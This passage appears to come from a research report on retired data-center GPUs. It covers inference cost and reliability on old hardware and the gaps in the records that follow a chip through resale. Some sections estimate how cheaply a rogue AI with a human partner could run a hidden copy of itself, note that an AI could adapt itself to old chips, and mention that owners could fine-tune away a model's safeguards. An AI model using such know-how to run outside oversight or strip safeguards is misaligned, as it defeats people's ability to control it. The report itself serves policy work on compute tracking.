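The cluster's speed ranking depends on the workload. On prompt-heavy requests to the small model, the whole cluster was 3.6 times as fast as one B200, but on output-heavy requests it was slower than one H100. With the large model, it was slower than every eight-GPU system in the table, including the A100s. In a third test, based on real chatbot conversations, the cluster was slightly faster than eight A100s on the large model, at 3,520 tokens per second compared with 3,402.

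In every test in the paper, the result for 128 V100s is an exact multiple of the result for one copy. For example, 223,936 is 32 times 6,998, and 1,512 is eight times 189. Measurements of a whole cluster are unlikely to come out so evenly, so the team probably measured one copy and multiplied. That is a fair way to estimate the output of 32 or eight independent copies, but it doesn't show how well 128 V100s would work together on one very large model.

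Two of the V100 results also look odd. The larger model needs almost nine times as much arithmetic per token as the smaller one. On prompt-heavy work, each newer GPU was 12 to 14 times slower with the larger model, but each V100 was 148 times slower. Perhaps the figure of 189 includes only generated tokens, while the others also include prompt tokens. Counting both would raise it to about 2,050 and reduce the slowdown to 14 times. The cluster would then reach about 16,400 tokens per second, almost twice the speed of eight A100s.

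The 254 tokens per second for the small model on output-heavy work is also odd. Each of the four V100s holds 4 GB of weights and can read them 225 times a second, so even one token per pass would give 225 tokens per second. The program apparently produced little more than one token per pass, although a well-filled batch should produce many. Better software might improve this result considerably. The table is good evidence that V100s can serve both models, but only a rough guide to how they compare with newer chips.

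### What the cost comparison leaves out

Cao and colleagues calculate that, on prompt-heavy work with the large model, the V100s deliver 3.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as the B200s. But their $600,000 price for eight B200s covers a complete system, while their $7,680 price for the V100 cluster covers only the 128 V100s at $60 each, although an appendix describes it as a total system cost.

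The table compares the cluster's throughput per dollar with the B200's, first for the V100s alone and then for the whole $22,000 system.

| Model and work | V100s only | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, prompt-heavy | 35 times the B200's | 12 times |
| 8B, output-heavy | 3.0 times | 1.1 times |
| 70B, prompt-heavy | 3.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 70B, output-heavy | 8.0 times | 2.8 times |

The old hardware is still cheaper for the work it does, but in two of the four cases the difference is too small to matter. The V100's clearer advantage is its low entry price. A small group can buy a working cluster for $22,000, while a B200 system costs about thirty times as much.

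Used A100s may be a better purchase than V100s for someone who plans to run a large model continuously. The team added three years of American electricity to the purchase price and calculated the cost of generating a million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model. Prompt-heavy work cost $0.07 on A100s and $0.26 on V100s, while output-heavy work cost $0.11 on A100s and $0.15 on V100s. The purchase prices cover only the GPUs.

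### Reliability

In a year, the 128-GPU cluster had 58 incidents that affected service, or about one every six days. Staff solved 50 of them by resetting a connection, restarting the program or rebooting a server. The other eight required replacing failed hardware: five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

Cao and colleagues report an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but they calculate it by dividing the eight failures, which include parts other than GPUs, by the 128 GPUs. Only one GPU failed, a rate of about 0.8%, which is close to the rates on the Delta supercomputer. Five of the cluster's 32 processors failed, or almost 16%. One GPU failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and is consistent with an annual rate as high as about 4%. The count also excludes weak GPUs that the team's stress tests had caught, so a buyer who skips such tests should expect a higher failure rate.

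The owner of such a cluster needs someone on hand to replace a part every six or seven weeks, usually a component found in any server rather than one of the old V100s. Resets are easier to automate, since a program can restart a server remotely.

### Electricity and carbon

Old chips use more electricity per token. For prompt-heavy work on the Chinese power grid, Cao and colleagues estimate that the cluster causes 3.7 times the carbon emissions per token of a B200 with the small model and 41 times with the large one. For output-heavy work, their estimates are 43 times with the small model and 16 times with the large one.

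These estimates depend on the throughput results, including the odd ones. If the figure of 189 tokens per second excludes the prompts, the penalty falls from 41 times to about four times, almost the same as for the small model.

Another problem has the opposite effect, making the V100's penalty look too small. Calculating backward from the published emissions suggests that the team assumed each V100 draws about 60 watts in every test, a fifth of its 300-watt rating and not much more than an idle V100 uses. The same calculation gives nearly 600 watts for the B200, or 59% of its rating. If every chip drew its rated power, the V100's penalty would be about three times as large as the paper states.

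Whether the cluster could pay for itself also depends on its power draw. The team says V100 systems could be "extremely profitable" because the cloud company Together AI charges $0.88 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model, while electricity for prompt-heavy work costs $0.20 at American prices. At the V100's full rated power, the electricity would cost about $1.02, so the cluster would lose money at Together AI's price. The true cost is probably between $0.20 and $1.02.

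Reusing a chip avoids the emissions from making a new one, but those are small. By the team's estimates, manufacturing a B200's processor and memory emits about 75 kg of carbon dioxide. One V100 running at full power on the American grid emits more than that in a month. But the source of the electricity can matter more than the age of the chip. On prompt-heavy work with the small model, V100s running on wind power emit less per token than a B200 on the Chinese grid.

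### How large the current open models are

The models the team tested are far smaller than the best open-weight models of late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index designed to track progress over time. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to its name.

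Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, its weights take about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Like many other large models, it uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which the layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time.

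This design suits old hardware because the chips read only a small part of the weights for each token. All the weights still have to be in memory, but a buyer can add memory cheaply by buying more old chips.

### Running a trillion-parameter model

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 has almost exactly one trillion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the weights should take 500 GB. The real file is larger because some layers keep more precision. The smallest version that preserves the quality of Moonshot's own release takes 543.6 GiB (584 GB), according to *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, ubergarm's collection of compressed copies of the model.

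One server with eight 80 GB A100s has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the model. Five servers with a total of 40 16 GB V100s have the same amount. Either setup leaves about 56 GB for the working memory the model needs for each conversation, which is enough for a few users but not for a busy commercial service.

A buyer can also compress the model further. The table lists several of ubergarm's versions and the number of chips needed to hold the weights alone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a test text, so lower is better.

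| Average bits per parameter | Size | Perplexity | 80 GB A100s | 16 GB V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.55 | 584 GB | 1.84 | 8 | 37 |
| 3.25 | 417 GB | 1.98 | 6 | 27 |
| 2.26 | 290 GB | 2.67 | 4 | 19 |
| 1.83 | 235 GB | 3.33 | 3 | 15 |

Going down to about 3 bits does little damage by this measure. Below that, the damage grows quickly, and ubergarm recommends the smallest version "only for the desperate".

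The V100s would also be fast enough to be useful. According to NVIDIA, Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits these take 16 GB, as much as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, so the upper limit for one user is again about 56 tokens per second. Layers stored at higher precision lower this limit somewhat. At 50 tokens per second, an AI agent would take about 17 minutes to write 50,000 tokens for a task.

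New chips are much better at serving many users. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* reports 3,449 tokens per second from each B200 while every user gets 50, so each GPU serves almost 70 users at once. The guide *Kimi K2.6* from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, recommends eight H200s (H100s with more memory), which together have about twice the memory the weights need. Such recommendations are for serving paying customers well, and an owner who wants a single working copy can manage with much less hardware.

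The owner may need only one or two GPUs. The settings that ubergarm publishes keep the model's experts in a server's ordinary memory and put only the remaining layers on a GPU. Ordinary memory is slower, at around 200 GB per second for a typical older server processor, so the model might write ten tokens per second or fewer. The server also needs about 600 GB of memory. That much memory was expensive in 2026, but no one would associate it with a large AI system.

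### The cost of old and older chips

The table compares A100s and V100s for running Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The A100 prices use Core 4 Solutions' asking price of about $10,800 per 80 GB A100, including the servers, and the V100 prices are a share of the DumpsterCluster's $22,000. Electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the American industrial price that Cao and colleagues use. The electricity estimates include only the accelerators and assume they run at rated power all year.

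| | K2.6 on 8 A100s | K2.6 on 40 V100s | K3.1 Pro on 24 A100s | K3.1 Pro on 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 640 GB | 1,920 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Purchase | $86,000 | $7,000 | $259,000 | $22,000 |
| Power | 3.2 kW | 12 kW | 9.6 kW | 38.4 kW |
| Electricity per year | $3,400 | $12,600 | $10,100 | $40,400 |

The A100 server for Kimi K2.6 costs $79,000 more than the V100s and saves about $9,200 in electricity each year, so the savings would take more than eight years to cover the difference. V100s are therefore cheaper for someone who wants to run only one copy of the model. The A100s are worth the extra money if the owner needs many more tokens or cannot supply and cool the 12 kilowatts that the V100s need.

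Kimi K3.1 Pro needs roughly 1.6 TB of memory, which fits in three A100 servers or in the DumpsterCluster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The total exceeds the nominal 1.4 TB for two reasons. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists several parts of Kimi K3 that Moonshot left uncompressed, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. The compressed parts also carry an extra scaling number for every 32 parameters.

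Kimi K3 would run slowly on V100s. If all 104 billion active parameters were stored at 4 bits, one user could get at most 17 tokens per second, but some layers are uncompressed, which would probably cut that speed by more than half. The owner could compress those layers too, but the model would lose some quality. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, and surely means modern ones.

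### Number formats and software

Besides having limited memory, the V100 can't calculate directly in the number formats that new models use. Its matrix units accept only one 16-bit format, FP16. The A100 added BF16, another 16-bit format, along with 8-bit and 4-bit integers. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the B200 added 4-bit ones.

The lack of BF16 support is inconvenient because developers release most large models in that format. BF16 covers a far wider range of values than FP16, whose largest number is 65,504. A program can convert the weights to FP16, but if a value exceeds that limit during a calculation, the model's output becomes meaningless. So someone has to test each model and rescale the parts that overflow.

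Kimi K3 uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values, according to Moonshot AI's description, *Kimi K3*. Neither the V100 nor the A100 can multiply numbers in these particular formats, so software has to unpack the weights to 16 bits just before using them. The compressed weights still save memory and bandwidth, but the old chips can't do the faster low-precision arithmetic.

The V100 also lacks current software, since CUDA 13 dropped support for it. Many programs use FlashAttention-2, a fast attention routine written for the A100 and later chips. The vLLM guide for Kimi K2.6 specifies a recent version of vLLM, and the prebuilt version may not run on a V100. The open-source program llama.cpp is more promising. Users can compile it with older versions of CUDA, and it can split a model by layers and read the 584 GB version of Kimi K2.6.

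Kimi K3 uses a newer attention design, so running it on V100s would probably require new low-level code. Cao and colleagues had to write their own program even for Llama, an older and simpler kind of model, and they left mixture-of-experts models out of their study. Such work used to require rare skills, but Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 can optimize GPU routines with little human help. A capable AI system might be able to adapt itself to old hardware, so software is a weaker barrier than it was a few years ago.

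### Why training is harder

Training demands much more of the same chips, starting with memory. Running a model takes only enough memory for the weights and some working space. Training it with the usual method also requires storing a correction for every parameter, two running averages of past corrections and a more precise copy of the weights. Training therefore takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte to run a model compressed to 4 bits. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 TB for training, equal to the memory of 1,000 V100s with 16 GB each, excluding working space.

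Training also moves far more data than inference. When several copies of a model train together on different text, they must combine their corrections to the model's weights after every step. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, each copy has 140 GB of corrections to share, while a pipeline that only runs the model passes 16 KB per token from one stage to the next. Cao and colleagues name the V100's slow links as one of the main reasons their approach suits inference and not training. They also cite training's need for large batches and careful handling of numerical precision.

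The arithmetic takes longest of all. Training requires about six operations per active parameter for each token. The vLLM guide says that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.6 on about 15 trillion tokens, starting from an earlier model. With 32 billion active parameters, that is:

6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

If the DumpsterCluster sustained 30% of its peak speed, a generous assumption, it would do 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and finish in about 19 years.

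Faults would slow training further, because each one stops the entire job. When the cluster serves the 70-billion-parameter model, a fault stops only one of eight copies. The cluster's rate of one incident every six days would be tolerable for training, but a cluster ten times as large would have one about every 15 hours.

Training on old chips is still possible. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its best model of 2020, on V100s, and the DumpsterCluster could do the same amount of arithmetic in about two years. Newer retired hardware is much more capable. At the same 30%, the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 Solutions listed on eBay could do the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6 in a little over five weeks if the buyer kept them together with their original network. Selling such a cluster in small lots therefore removes most of its value for training but hardly any of its value for running models.

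Adjusting an existing model is also much easier than training a new one. The DumpsterCluster would need about 17 minutes of arithmetic at the same 30% to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama on another 100 million tokens, which is enough to change its behavior considerably. So an owner of old chips who can't create a strong model may still be able to remove the safeguards from a small one.

### The cost of one running copy

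A rogue AI that needed about as much memory as Kimi K2.6 could run on V100s that cost $7,000, plus up to $12,600 a year for electricity. A100s would cost about $86,000, plus $3,400 a year for electricity. Renting eight A100s at $1.30 an hour each costs about $91,000 a year, so buying them would pay off in roughly 12 months, and no provider could switch them off. Buying the V100s and running them for the first year would cost less than a quarter of that rent, even with some spending on cooling.

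Many small businesses and some individuals could afford these sums, so cost would hardly stop a rogue AI with a willing human partner from running one copy. The model's size is less certain, because companies don't publish the sizes of their proprietary models, and a stolen one might need several times as much memory. One copy of the weights can handle several conversations at once, so it might act as several agents, though all of them would be slow on V100s.

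Power is the first practical difficulty. Drawing twelve kilowatts day and night uses about as much electricity as ten average American homes, and all of it turns into heat. A small workshop with a suitable electrical connection could handle this, but an ordinary apartment could not. The A100 server, whose chips draw 3.2 kilowatts, would be much easier to hide.

Running a thousand copies of Kimi K2.6 would take 40,000 V100s, slightly fewer than the Summit and Sierra supercomputers had in total. At $60 each, the chips would cost $2.4 million. Running them at full power would take 12 megawatts and cost $12.6 million a year, more than five times the price of the chips. They would also fill 5,000 servers, while A100s would fill 1,000 for the same work.

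The owner would therefore run out of power and space long before running out of money for V100s. A 12-megawatt supply requires a utility agreement and an industrial building with substantial cooling. The owner would also need staff, because about seven parts would fail every day at the DumpsterCluster's hardware failure rate.

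## What records follow a chip after it is retired

Nearly every company that handles a retired A100 keeps some record of it. Until the operator sells the chip, those records usually include its serial number. After the sale, they may list it only as one of several hundred A100s in a shipment. No company or public agency combines these records, so anyone trying to trace a chip has to ask the companies that handled it one by one.

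### One A100 and its seven holders

Each data center A100 has a serial number, both on a label and in the small permanent memory that holds its firmware and settings. Its owner can read the number with nvidia-smi, a monitoring program that comes with Nvidia's driver. The permanent memory also holds a count of past memory errors and a list of the faulty rows that the chip has replaced with spares. This information stays with the chip through every sale. A buyer can learn something about the chip's health from it, but nothing about its previous owners.

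The table lists the records created as a typical A100 SXM module passes from Nvidia to a buyer on an online marketplace. Most entries describe ordinary business practice, which varies by company. In the United States, investigators can generally demand any of these records with a subpoena or court order, so the last column lists who can see them without one.

| Holder | What it writes down | Chip's serial number | How long it keeps the record | Who can see it |
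|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Manufacture, first sale, warranty claims | Yes | No published limit | Nvidia |
| Server maker | Parts in each server, customer, repairs | Usually, linked to the server's own number | At least the warranty period, often three to five years | The maker and its customer |
| Cloud operator | Location, faults, repairs, date of removal | Almost certainly | Company policy; tax records for about three years after the sale | The operator, its auditors, sometimes its lenders |
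| ITAD firm | Receipt, test results, erasure certificates, invoice | If the client's contract or a warranty calls for it | Typically at least three years | The firm, its auditors, partly the client |
| Broker | Purchase and sale invoices, shipping papers | Sometimes | As long as tax law requires, often three years or more | The broker and the tax authorities |
| Marketplace | Accounts, listing, payment, delivery address | Rarely, perhaps in a photograph | Company policy | The marketplace; each party sees its own side |
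| Final buyer | A receipt, or an entry in a company's equipment list | Only if the buyer chooses | No general duty for a private person | The buyer |

Nvidia and the server maker need a chip's serial number for warranty claims, and the operator needs it to find one faulty chip among thousands. A broker who sells "as is" has much less use for serial numbers, but a dealer who offers a warranty needs them, because otherwise a customer could return somebody else's broken A100. This need may keep more serial numbers on record than any industry standard does.

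### What R2 asks a recycler to record

R2v3 is the third version of Responsible Recycling, a voluntary standard for companies that refurbish, resell or recycle electronics. Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI) publishes the standard, and many ITAD firms hold R2v3 certification because large clients ask for it.

According to SERI's *Summary of R2 CORE Requirements* (2021), a certified facility must keep detailed records of the equipment it receives, what happens to it there and what it ships out. These records do not have to trace each item. Under SERI's *Summary reports for tracking throughput*, the summary of outgoing shipments must give the recipient's name and location, the type and quantity of equipment, the date and a shipment identifier. It could describe the equipment simply as "A100 SXM4, 200 units".

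The facility also has to keep commercial documents such as invoices and bills of lading. SERI's *Audit Guidance to Inbound and Outbound Transaction Sheets* tells auditors to sample transactions and check whether two records of each list the same goods and parties. Auditors may be able to follow individual serial numbers if the client's contract required the facility to record them. If the buyer is a private individual, auditors may abbreviate the name and address in their own notes to protect privacy.

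Serial numbers are optional inside the warehouse too. R2 categories describe the condition of equipment and whether it still holds data. According to SERI's *Identifying equipment with R2 equipment categories (REC)*, a facility can link these categories to serial numbers or barcodes, or assign them to a storage area. Every module on a particular shelf might then count as tested and working.

Microsoft, or any other client, can demand more than this in its contract, such as a list of each item's serial number and buyer. An ITAD firm that scans each item on arrival could supply that list cheaply. R2 leaves the decision on whether to require one to the client and the ITAD firm.

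### Where R2 tracking ends

A certified facility must treat all incoming equipment as an "R2 Controlled Stream" until the equipment has been evaluated. SERI's *R2 Controlled Streams* applies this label to drives that still hold data, untested equipment that might be reusable, and anything that contains a "Focus Material", meaning a material that needs special handling. Circuit boards are a Focus Material, so the label covers an untested A100.

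When a facility passes on controlled equipment, it must both check that the recipient is suitable and track where the equipment goes next. SERI's *Transparency vs. Downstream Vendor Qualifications* describes these as separate duties that companies often confuse. A facility can vet its customer properly and still fail to find out where that customer sends the equipment.

Tracking can end in two places, one of which is the first recipient that also holds an R2v3 certificate, since that company has duties of its own. SERI's *Verifying the entire downstream chain* allows a facility to stop there if the facility registers its part of the chain with SERI. If the facility wants to know the rest of the chain, the certified recipient must give it the names and locations of the later companies.

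The other is "final disposition", which under R2 equipment reaches either when a recycler has recovered its materials or when someone has documented that it works and holds no data. SERI's *R2 Equipment Categorization* (2020) states that working equipment is "not subject to downstream R2 control". SERI's *R2v3 Appendix Applicability Guidance* confirms that the rules on checking downstream companies don't apply to buyers who receive only tested, working products with no data on them.

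Suppose a certified ITAD firm receives three A100s. The first doesn't work, so the firm must track its circuit board to a company that recovers the metal, or at least to another certified facility. The second is untested and goes to a certified refurbisher, which takes over the duty to track it. The third passes testing, and the firm sells it to a broker. The firm keeps the invoice, but R2 doesn't require it to ask the broker about the next buyer.

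R2 therefore requires tracking a broken accelerator further than a working one. This makes sense for a standard meant to prevent pollution and data leaks, because a working A100 with no data on it presents little risk of either. Someone worried about who can run a dangerous model would want the working chips tracked further.

R2 has a separate route for specialized equipment that a facility can't fully test. It might suit SXM modules, which need a matching board, although SERI's examples are telecom and medical devices. A facility using this route must verify that the part and serial numbers are accurate. Serial numbers appear nowhere else in R2's categories of working products. But equipment that passes the check also counts as functioning, so nobody has to track it after the sale.

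Brokers who never handle the goods can also hold R2 certification. Like other certified facilities, they must verify the whole downstream chain, except for tested, working products. A broker without certification has no obligations to SERI.

### e-Stewards

The main alternative to R2 is e-Stewards. *Special Requirements for SIN 562112*, from the US government's purchasing agency, GSA, describes how e-Stewards began. The Basel Action Network, an environmental group, first asked recyclers to sign a pledge. The pledge kept some toxic waste out of developing countries, but it didn't distinguish careful firms from unscrupulous ones well enough. The group then created a certification standard with several companies in the industry.

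e-Stewards is stricter than R2 about exports of hazardous waste, and requires its members to hold NAID AAA, a certification for companies that destroy data. The Basel Action Network has also hidden GPS trackers in old electronics to see where recyclers really send them. This is a much better test than reading a recycler's paperwork, but it follows a small sample of devices and its purpose is to catch illegal dumping.

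The main e-Stewards controls were written for waste and exports, and a tested A100 that an American firm sells to an American buyer is neither. The standard may make the seller keep better records of testing and erasure, but it gives investigators no register of who owns working chips. It probably adds little to R2 for tracing an accelerator.

### Certificates of erasure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known American guidance on removing data from old equipment, Special Publication 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote the July draft of its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, and NIST released the final version that September. Companies can follow it voluntarily.

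The draft recommends a certificate for each piece of storage that an organization has wiped or destroyed. The certificate should list the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, who verified the result and how, and the date and place. It should also list the item's destination "if known". BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, from a company that sells erasure software, confirms that the final version still includes the serial number.

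A sanitization certificate can be a very good record for a disk. It links a specific disk to its owner on a specific date, and sometimes names the next owner. But an organization that retires many items holding data of very low confidentiality may skip the certificates. According to the draft, a certificate also proves only that somebody sanitized a particular item. To find out whether any items went missing on the way, the organization needs to compare the certificates with earlier records.

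A GPU is a borderline case. Chandramouli and Hibbard count random access memory as storage, which would include an accelerator's main memory. But they advise organizations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power, and the A100's main memory loses its contents when the power is off. They suggest asking the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", a document that lists which parts of a product retain data. For an A100, the remaining question would be about the small permanent memory that holds the firmware.

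R2 leads to a similar conclusion. SERI's *Identifying Data Storage Devices [Core 6(a)(3)]* defines data as private, personally identifiable, confidential, licensed or proprietary information, and excludes information that came with the equipment from its manufacturer, which would normally include Nvidia's firmware. SERI's *Examples of Common Characteristics of Select Electronic Devices* (2021) doesn't mention GPUs, but it lists a desktop computer's "sister cards" without a note about data, though it includes one for hard drives. These examples aren't binding, and SERI expects facilities to check each model because similar devices can differ.

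SERI requires a facility to treat equipment as unsanitized until it has been checked, which gives A100 modules some protection on arrival. Once the facility has checked the A100, it can classify a whole batch as "non-data devices". R2 does not then require an erasure record for each module.

When an ITAD firm takes apart an AI server with eight A100s, each drive may get a certificate with a serial number, even if the firm shreds the drive. The A100s are worth far more and will be used again, but they may be recorded as a single line on an invoice.

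### Microsoft's kilograms

The public figures that operators give for reuse contain even less detail. Microsoft calculates its reuse and recycling rate from weight:

Rate = (kg reused + kg recycled × recycling efficiency) / total kg disposed of

Recycling efficiency is the share of the material that a recycler recovers. Reused equipment counts at its full weight. If Microsoft disposed of 1,000 kg of hardware, and buyers reused 600 kg while recyclers processed the other 400 kg at 80% efficiency, the rate would be (600 + 320) / 1,000, or 92%.

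If the buyers had reused another 10 kg instead of recycling it, the rate would have risen to 92.2%. Ten kilograms is roughly the weight of eight A100 PCIe cards, which would have cost at least $56,000 second-hand in 2026 if they were the 80 GB version, but it could also be the weight of part of a steel case. The formula is reasonable for measuring waste, but the result would be nearly the same whether a company sold all its accelerators or shredded them.

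Microsoft's software flags unusual figures in the reports that buyers send back, and its staff then try to reconcile them with the buyer. This check should catch a buyer that reports more kilograms than it received, but it wouldn't reveal whether a reused module went to a university or to an anonymous customer on eBay.

Microsoft holds much more detailed data about hardware it still owns. It tracks components through shipping, receipt, testing, packing and storage, and counts the servers it has repaired with harvested parts. It advises other companies to use technology that can track a component throughout its life. Microsoft doesn't mention serial numbers in the white paper, but testing a part, storing it and installing it in another server would be difficult without some way to identify it.

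Microsoft can probably establish which batch a given accelerator left in and which vetted bidder on its Circularity Hub bought that batch. An investigator would then know which company to question next. The sustainability figures don't include either fact, and the buyer's weight reports add nothing to them.

### Lenders and warranty departments

A lender that takes accelerators as collateral has good reason to know where they are. In the United States, the lender usually protects its claim by filing a financing statement with a state office. The public can search these filings, which name the borrower and lender and describe the collateral. But the description may be as broad as "all assets", and the offices index filings by the borrower's name, so nobody can look up a chip by its serial number.

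A financing statement normally lapses after five years unless the lender renews it, and some A100s will still be in their first data center then. The loan contract may also come with a private list of servers and serial numbers. Lenders to CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid sales of the hardware, and a lender with such a ban would presumably check the list from time to time. Once the borrower repays the loan, the lender has no more reason to track the hardware.

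Nvidia's warranty records are the closest thing to a central list of accelerators. Owners have to check each unit's coverage with the company, so Nvidia must be able to match a serial number to a product and its warranty. It should also know which server maker or distributor first bought the chip. It learns about later owners only if they contact the company, and someone who bought a five-year-old A100 without a manufacturer's warranty has little reason to.

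Server makers have similar databases. Dell, for example, gives each server a "service tag" and lets an owner transfer the tag to the next owner. A buyer of a complete server who wants support might well want this transfer. But the tag is assigned to the whole server, so if a broker removes its eight A100s and sells them separately, Dell's database may still list them in that server.

### Tax forms and export declarations

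Tax authorities want to know how much a seller made, and rarely need to know which chip was sold. An American marketplace reports a seller's income on Form 1099-K if the seller has received more than $20,000 from over 200 transactions in a year. The form gives the seller's name, tax number and total receipts, but doesn't describe the goods or name the buyers.

The 200-transaction rule also means that a marketplace may not have to report a large sale. If a dealer's only sale of the year through a marketplace were 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million, the marketplace would not have to file the form unless the buyer paid by card. The dealer would still owe tax on any profit and would need an invoice to support its accounts.

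Other tax records identify buyers. A broker who buys equipment for resale normally gives the seller a certificate with the broker's name and registration number to avoid paying sales tax. A business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report the payer to the US Treasury. Both records could help an investigator who is already looking into a particular sale, but neither has to include a serial number.

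Exports are better documented, at least for the first sale abroad. An American exporter generally must file an electronic declaration if the goods of one type in a shipment are worth more than $2,500, or if the shipment needs a license. The declaration lists the exporter, the foreign recipient, the quantity and the value, but has no field for a chip's serial number. Exporters must keep their records for five years. The declarations are confidential by law, though customs and export officials can use them.

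Old chips can be cheap enough for a shipment to fall below the value threshold for an export declaration. Forty V100s, which together have enough memory to hold a compressed version of Kimi K2.6, would have cost about $2,400 at the bulk price of March 2026. If the chips needed no license for the destination country, their value would not require the dealer to file a declaration.

A clause of the R2 standard, quoted in a consultancy's collection titled *R2 Documentation Requirements*, also requires a facility to document the legality of every international shipment it makes directly, including shipments of working equipment. For later shipments by other companies, the requirement covers only controlled streams, so it again excludes a tested A100 that a broker sends abroad.

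### Marketplace checks and second-hand dealer laws

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires American online marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers and collect their bank account numbers, tax numbers and contact details. These records might help trace accelerators sold on eBay.

The act's test for a high-volume seller counts only "new or unused consumer products", and a seller must make at least 200 such sales, worth $5,000 or more in total, within a year. A consumer product is something people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, a definition that does not fit an A100 well. A dealer who sold only used A100s, even a thousand of them, would therefore not qualify. If the same dealer also met the threshold with new keyboards, the marketplace would have to verify the dealer's identity, which could incidentally help an investigator.

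The European Union's Digital Services Act requires larger marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses to collect the identity and payment details of every business seller, whether it sells new or used goods. The rule does not cover private sellers or trading sites that serve only businesses.

Marketplaces collect much of this information anyway, because they have to pay sellers and deal with fraud. They also have the buyer's name and delivery address, which the INFORM Act doesn't require them to collect. This makes eBay's private records some of the most useful in the chain, if the parties complete the sale there.

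Second-hand dealer laws require records that are closer to what an investigator would want. American states and cities wrote these laws to help the police find stolen goods, and they vary widely. California's is among the broader ones, covering businesses that buy and sell any used property with a serial number, not just household goods. Dealers must report what they acquire to the police, including the serial number and the seller's identity.

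As written, this law can cover business equipment, including an A100 that a California dealer buys from a company. But it has several exemptions, and it isn't clear how many ITAD firms and brokers report servers under it. Even a complete report would identify who sold the chip to the dealer, but not who bought it next. The report would also stay in a system that police search for stolen property, and a retired A100 usually isn't stolen.

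### Morgan Stanley's missing devices

In the best-documented case of these records failing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Morgan Stanley's wealth management business $35 million in September 2022 over how it disposed of old equipment. According to the SEC's order, the failures went back to 2015 and affected the personal information of about 15 million customers.

Morgan Stanley hired a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data to take thousands of hard drives and servers out of service. The movers at first worked with a specialist firm that was supposed to wipe or destroy the drives, but later began selling devices to another company instead. Some ended up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them.

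Morgan Stanley learned in 2017 that its data was still on drives sold online, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of them wrote to say that he could read it. The bank recovered some of the devices, but the SEC found that it had not recovered the vast majority. In a separate project to replace branch-office servers, the bank compared its records with the equipment and discovered that 42 servers were missing, but the records did not show where they had gone.

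The Morgan Stanley case shows how quickly an owner can lose track of its hardware after handing it to a contractor. The bank was heavily regulated, and the devices held the kind of data that the industry's standards exist to protect, yet they were beyond its reach after only a few sales. A company that retires GPUs has less reason to watch its contractor, because no customer's privacy depends on where the GPUs go.

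The order does not mention accelerators and is not evidence that cloud companies lose them. Microsoft and Amazon sort their old hardware in their own facilities, and people count used A100s more carefully than old disks because a single A100 can be worth more than a box of disks. Contractors' practices have probably also improved since 2015, partly because of this case.

How the failure was discovered is perhaps more worrying. The consultant knew whom to contact because the drives contained the bank's files, but the buyer of a missing A100 would find a serial number and a count of memory errors, and nothing to suggest that anyone was looking for the chip.

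### Can anyone trace one chip?

A retired A100 that has passed through seven holders may have left dozens of records, some of them detailed, but these records are difficult to connect. How difficult depends on what the investigator already has.

A retired chip is easiest to trace when the police have seized it. They can read its serial number, ask Nvidia who bought it first, and work forward through the server maker and the operator. They can also work backward from the person who had it, using receipts, bank payments and marketplace accounts. The two searches may meet around the ITAD firm. If one broker in the middle kept no records, investigators still know who held the chip before and after that broker.

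Finding a chip that is still in use is much harder, because an investigator can only follow its sales forward from seller to buyer. Suppose an ITAD firm sold 1,000 A100s in lots of 50 to 20 brokers, and each broker sold to ten customers. If neither the firm nor the brokers recorded the serial numbers they sold, an investigator looking for one chip would have 200 customers to check. If only the ITAD firm's invoices listed serial numbers, the investigator would have ten.

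Each resale adds another chance that the trail of records will break. If 70% of sales left a surviving record with the serial number, and each sale were independent of the others, about 34% of chips would have a complete trail after three sales and about 17% after five. The 70% is an assumption, and the true rate is probably much higher for a dealer with a warranty to honor than for a private seller on a forum.

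Chips may also outlast their records. Many of these records need to be kept for only three to five years, while accelerators appear to fail at a rate of around 1% a year or less. A chip that a broker sold in 2027 could easily still be running in 2032, by which time the broker may have deleted the invoice or gone out of business.

A prosecutor in the United States with enough subpoenas could probably reconstruct the history of many individual chips, at least up to the first private cash sale. The prosecutor would first need a reason to investigate that particular chip and, if it had gone abroad, another government's help, which can take months. Nobody, including Nvidia, can enter a serial number into a database and see who owns the chip today, or get a list of everyone who holds more than a hundred used A100s.

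## Laws and proposals for tracking chips after the first sale

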